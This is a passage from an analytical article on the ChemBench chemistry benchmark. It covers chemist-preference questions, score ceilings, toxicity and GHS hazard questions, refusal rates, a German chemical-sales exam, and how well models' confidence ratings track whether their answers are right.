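The correct answer here is a chemist's choice rather than a measured property. Chemists may agree because they have learned from experience which structures cause trouble, or because they were taught the same habits. A model that disagrees with them could be right about which molecule would make the better drug. How often chemists agree with each other also limits how high a model can reasonably score. If two chemists chose the same molecule in 70% of pairs, a model that matched one of them 70% of the time would be doing as well as the other chemist.

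Improving how models read structures may not fix this, because a model could identify every atom and ring in both molecules and still fail to predict which features chemists dislike. GPT-6.2 Astra showed a similar gap on MedChemBench, where it was far better at reading structures than at choosing compounds.

Newer systems may do slightly better than chance. The agent system that Acharya and colleagues tested scored 56% on the preference questions. If it answered all 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so its small lead over guessing is unlikely to be luck.

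The preference pairs also limit how high a model is likely to score overall. If all 1,000 are in the corpus, a model that guessed on them and answered everything else correctly would score about 82%. *SciEvalKit* reports 73.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest ChemBench score of the models it lists. If that model guessed on the preference pairs, it got about 86% of the other questions right.

The ceiling is another reason to doubt the scores of around 83% in the *Intern-S1* report. To reach them, a model would need to be much better than chance on the preference questions or nearly perfect on everything else. *SciEvalKit*, from the same Shanghai laboratory, reports 69.8% for o3 and 70.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 81.6% and 82.8% in the *Intern-S1* report.

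## Safety questions and misplaced confidence

ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions test whether a model can tell how dangerous a chemical is, not whether it would help someone misuse one. Models did poorly on these questions in the original study. When researchers asked some of the best models to rate their confidence in their answers, most gave ratings that had little relation to whether the answers were right.

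### What the hazard questions ask

Many of the questions are based on the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the international scheme for warning labels on chemical bottles. The labels carry pictograms, such as a flame or a skull and crossbones, and standard hazard statements, such as "toxic if swallowed". The statements cover dangers to health and the environment, as well as physical dangers such as fire. *MolSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of molecules that AI systems generate, sorts 68 of these hazard statements into five levels of severity. Other ChemBench questions ask for the allowed daily intake of a substance.

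Methanol, for example, has three hazard pictograms: the flame, the skull and crossbones, and the symbol for serious long-term or organ damage. Under ChemBench's all-or-nothing marking, an answer that leaves out the skull and crossbones scores zero, and so does one that adds a fourth pictogram. The first mistake could get someone poisoned, while the second is only overcautious. A low score on pictogram questions therefore doesn't show how many of the errors were dangerous.

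Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models available by July 2025 on ChemBench's 675 toxicity and safety questions. The best score was 47.7%. The lab also gave the models WMDP-Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons and explosives, and measured how many of 454 openly harmful chemistry questions they refused to answer.

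| Model | ChemBench toxicity and safety, correct | WMDP-Chemistry, correct | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 47.7% | 72.3% | 23.1% |
| o4-mini | 47.6% | 71.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 69.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 79.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40.1% | 69.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0% | 53.2% | 92.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest on hazard knowledge but refused harmful questions most often, so a ChemBench safety score is a poor guide to how a model handles misuse. Shanghai AI Lab counts a high score as a risk, arguing that knowledge of toxicity could help an attacker. That concern seems exaggerated for most of these questions, because the hazard information on a bottle's label is public. The more likely harm is that a wrong answer hurts someone trying to work safely.

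The lab has no measured expert score for the ChemBench questions and provisionally sets expert level at 80%. That looks too high for chemists working from memory, because the best ChemBench volunteer probably got only about a third of the whole subset right.

These 675 questions make up about 24% of the corpus, so a model that got 48% of them right would need about 94% on the rest to reach the overall score of 83% in the *Intern-S1* report.

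Models may have lost some marks because they refused to answer, rather than because they lacked the knowledge. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety filters lowered scores on ChemBench's toxicity questions, and describes similar behaviour in its own tests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to classify the odour of the nerve agent tabun. For a chemical weapons precursor, it answered correctly when given the SMILES string but refused when given the name. LamaLab's *Welcome to ChemBench* says the benchmark's software can report refusals, so researchers can separate the two causes.

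### Why searching the literature didn't help

The ChemBench group attributes the weak scores to the facts being in specialist databases. *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation* names two, PubChem and Gestis. A model may have been trained on a lot of text about methanol, but an obscure compound may have little written about it outside its database record.

Reasoning can make up for some missing facts. A chemist who sees a peroxide group in an unfamiliar structure will suspect that the compound could explode. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, turning on extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 38.4% to 44.9%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with it. These effects are small compared with the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models on ChemIQ's structure questions, as one would expect if the main problem were missing facts.

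PaperQA2 is a possible remedy because it can look things up. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. An LLM turns the question into a keyword search for papers, and the system ranks passages from them. The LLM then summarises the top-ranked passages and scores their relevance. The system can follow citations to more papers or search again before it writes an answer.

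It does this well. Skarlinski and colleagues tested it on 248 questions whose answers were buried in the body of a research paper. When it gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related science, and who had about a week and any online tools they wanted. (Over all the questions, including those it declined to answer, it roughly tied with them.)

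But the system searches papers, which are the wrong place to look for a hazard label. A toxicology paper might report the dose that killed half the rats in an experiment. Someone then has to compare that dose with the GHS thresholds to get the hazard statement, which goes into a database or a safety data sheet. PaperQA2's failure on ChemBench is therefore weak evidence against giving models tools in general. An agent that could look up compounds in PubChem would probably do much better, because their records would often contain the answer.

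Extra documents can also make answers worse. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a blog post on the laboratory safety benchmark LabSafety Bench, discusses an experiment in which most models became less accurate when researchers gave them passages from official safety guidance. The researchers attributed the drop to correct but general passages that distracted the models from important details in the question. The models were already old when the results came out, and looking up one compound's record is a much narrower task, so the experiment is mainly a reason not to assume that adding general safety documents helps.

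### The German sales exam

The models did far better on questions from an exam that people in Germany take to sell certain dangerous chemicals. GPT-4 answered 71% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61%, which Heidenreich describes as enough to pass. The chemists scored 3% on the subset they were given.

The official question catalogue helps to explain the chemists' score. BLAC, a joint body of Germany's federal and state governments, published the 2010 edition as *Gemeinsamer Fragenkatalog der Länder (GFK) für die Sachkundeprüfung*. The first five of the nine chapters in its basic part are about law, and they fill roughly 48 of that part's 68 pages. One question asks which federal office is responsible for chemicals under the Chemicals Act, and another asks whether giving a substance away counts as placing it on the market. A chemist can have a long career in the laboratory without needing to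 know either answer.

Actual exam candidates have help that the chemists may not have had. One regional authority, the Regierungspräsidium Tübingen, generally lets them bring unannotated copies of the legal texts (*Hinweise zur Sachkundeprüfung nach § 11 ChemVerbotsV*, 2024). They can also study the catalogue beforehand and retake the exam as often as they like.

The marking is also harsh. Questions in the catalogue have four options, often with more than one correct. If ChemBench kept this format, someone ticking boxes at random would match the key about 7% of the time. The chemists scored 3%, which is no better than that, so they probably didn't know the rules and either guessed or gave up.

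The chemists' 3% score may also come from very few questions. If all 19 chemists answered two exam questions each, one correct answer out of 38 would be 2.6%, which rounds to 3%. It is also unclear whether the models' scores cover the same questions as the chemists'. With ten questions, a score of 71% would have a standard error of about 14 points. The models' lead over the chemists would still be clear, but the ten-point difference between GPT-4 and Claude could easily be due to chance.

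The models had another advantage, because the laws and the catalogue, including its answers, are online. They may have learned the rules from the laws or seen the questions. The catalogue lists the answers separately at the back, so a model would have to remember more than one passage to match them to the questions, but copies on other websites may well put each question and answer together.

Heidenreich takes the contrast to suggest that success on textbook questions doesn't carry over to deeper reasoning or to knowledge outside the training text. The results fit the claim about knowledge, but the claim about reasoning doesn't follow from them, because the exam and label questions both mostly test recall and differ mainly in how often the facts appear in ordinary text.

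*ChEmREF*, a later benchmark (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025), gives a better idea of how well exam scores reflect practical ability. It tested six models on 865 questions from online quizzes on hazardous materials, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.9%. It also asked the models for advice on chemical emergencies and compared their answers with the official guidebook that emergency responders use. GPT-4o earned 52.7% of the available credit. Where the advice involved a number, such as an evacuation distance, its average error was twice the guidebook's value. Models often left the number out or made it far too large. Overstating an evacuation distance is safer than understating it, but evacuating a whole district because of a small leak also has drawbacks.

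### How sure were the models?

The group also asked several top models to rate their confidence in each answer on a scale of 1 to 5. If the ratings are reliable, a user can accept the confident answers and check the rest.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%. It is well calibrated if eight are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only five are.

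Besides good calibration, a user needs a model's confidence to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, a separate property called discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its overall accuracy. A model that gets six of ten answers right and says "60%" every time has no calibration error, but its ratings don't help a user identify the four wrong answers.

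ChemBench's confidence test mostly measures discrimination, meaning whether models give higher ratings to their right answers than to their wrong ones. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so it is hard to say what share of answers with that rating should be right. For most models, Heidenreich reports no meaningful correlation between confidence and correctness. Chemistry World, covering the 2024 preprint, likewise reported that models could not accurately evaluate their own performance.

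Two specific cases are weaker evidence than this general finding. In one, a set of safety questions, GPT-4 rated its confidence at 1.0 out of 5 for its only correct answer and at an average of 4.0 for its six wrong ones. The low rating for the correct answer could be chance. Even if the ratings were unrelated to correctness, the correct answer would get the lowest of the seven at least one time in seven, and someone looking through many models and topics would expect to find a few such cases. The average of 4.0 for the wrong answers is more worrying, because most people would take a 4 out of 5 as a sign that they needn't check, and so would accept wrong answers.

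For questions about GHS pictograms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence rating was 2.0 when it was right and 1.83 when it was wrong. An average of 1.83 requires at least six whole-number ratings, and if there were exactly six, raising one by a single point would erase the difference. These ratings wouldn't help a user pick out the correct answers. But both averages are low, so a user who took the ratings seriously would rightly look up the label.

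### Doubt in people and in models

In Körner's press release, Jablonka says that the chemists sometimes openly said they could not answer with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence. His main example is NMR prediction, but he warns more generally that such answers "can lead to problems in sensitive areas of research".

The contrast is plausible, but the press release gives no confidence ratings for the chemists to compare with the models'. People who hesitate more often aren't necessarily better calibrated, because they may also hesitate when they are right. Claude's low confidence ratings on pictograms also don't fit the description of an overly confident model.

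The warning matters most for people who can't spot a bad answer. A chemist who reads that methanol is harmless will notice the mistake, but Heidenreich mentions that students and the general public may ask safety-critical questions without being able to judge the reply. They can't rely on the model's own confidence rating either, so it is sensible for them to read the safety data sheet even when the answer sounds certain.

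### What a stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence is text it produces in response to a prompt, and it may not match other signs of uncertainty. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that such ratings change with the wording of the request, although larger models were more stable. ChemBench's ratings might have been different if the group had asked for a percentage.

The models may also contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal in models' internal activity of whether an answer was likely to be right. This signal was almost unrelated to the models' stated confidence, and adjusting the stated confidence to match it reduced calibration error considerably. Inaccurate confidence ratings on ChemBench are therefore a good reason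 to distrust those ratings, but they don't prove that the models lack usable information about their own errors.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated ChemBench's confidence test on newer models. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) asks models for a confidence between 0 and 1 on chemistry questions, but it uses questions with a single correct option and focuses on a training method called on-policy distillation.

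Results from outside chemistry are mixed. On scientific questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests). These models mostly gave the same few high confidence scores whether their answers were right or wrong.

The best recent models did much better in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, where lower is better. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time can expect a score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875.

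Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. Opus 4.6's probabilities also clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, which most models failed to do on ChemBench. But five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, even though it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

One of the four question types resembles the hazard questions in that a model either remembers the answer or doesn't. It asks for a particular word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these questions. It is reasonable to expect the best 2026 models to rate their hazard answers better than GPT-4 did, but not to expect this of the small, cheap ones. Anyone with access to the models could check this using the 675 public questions on toxicity and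 safety.
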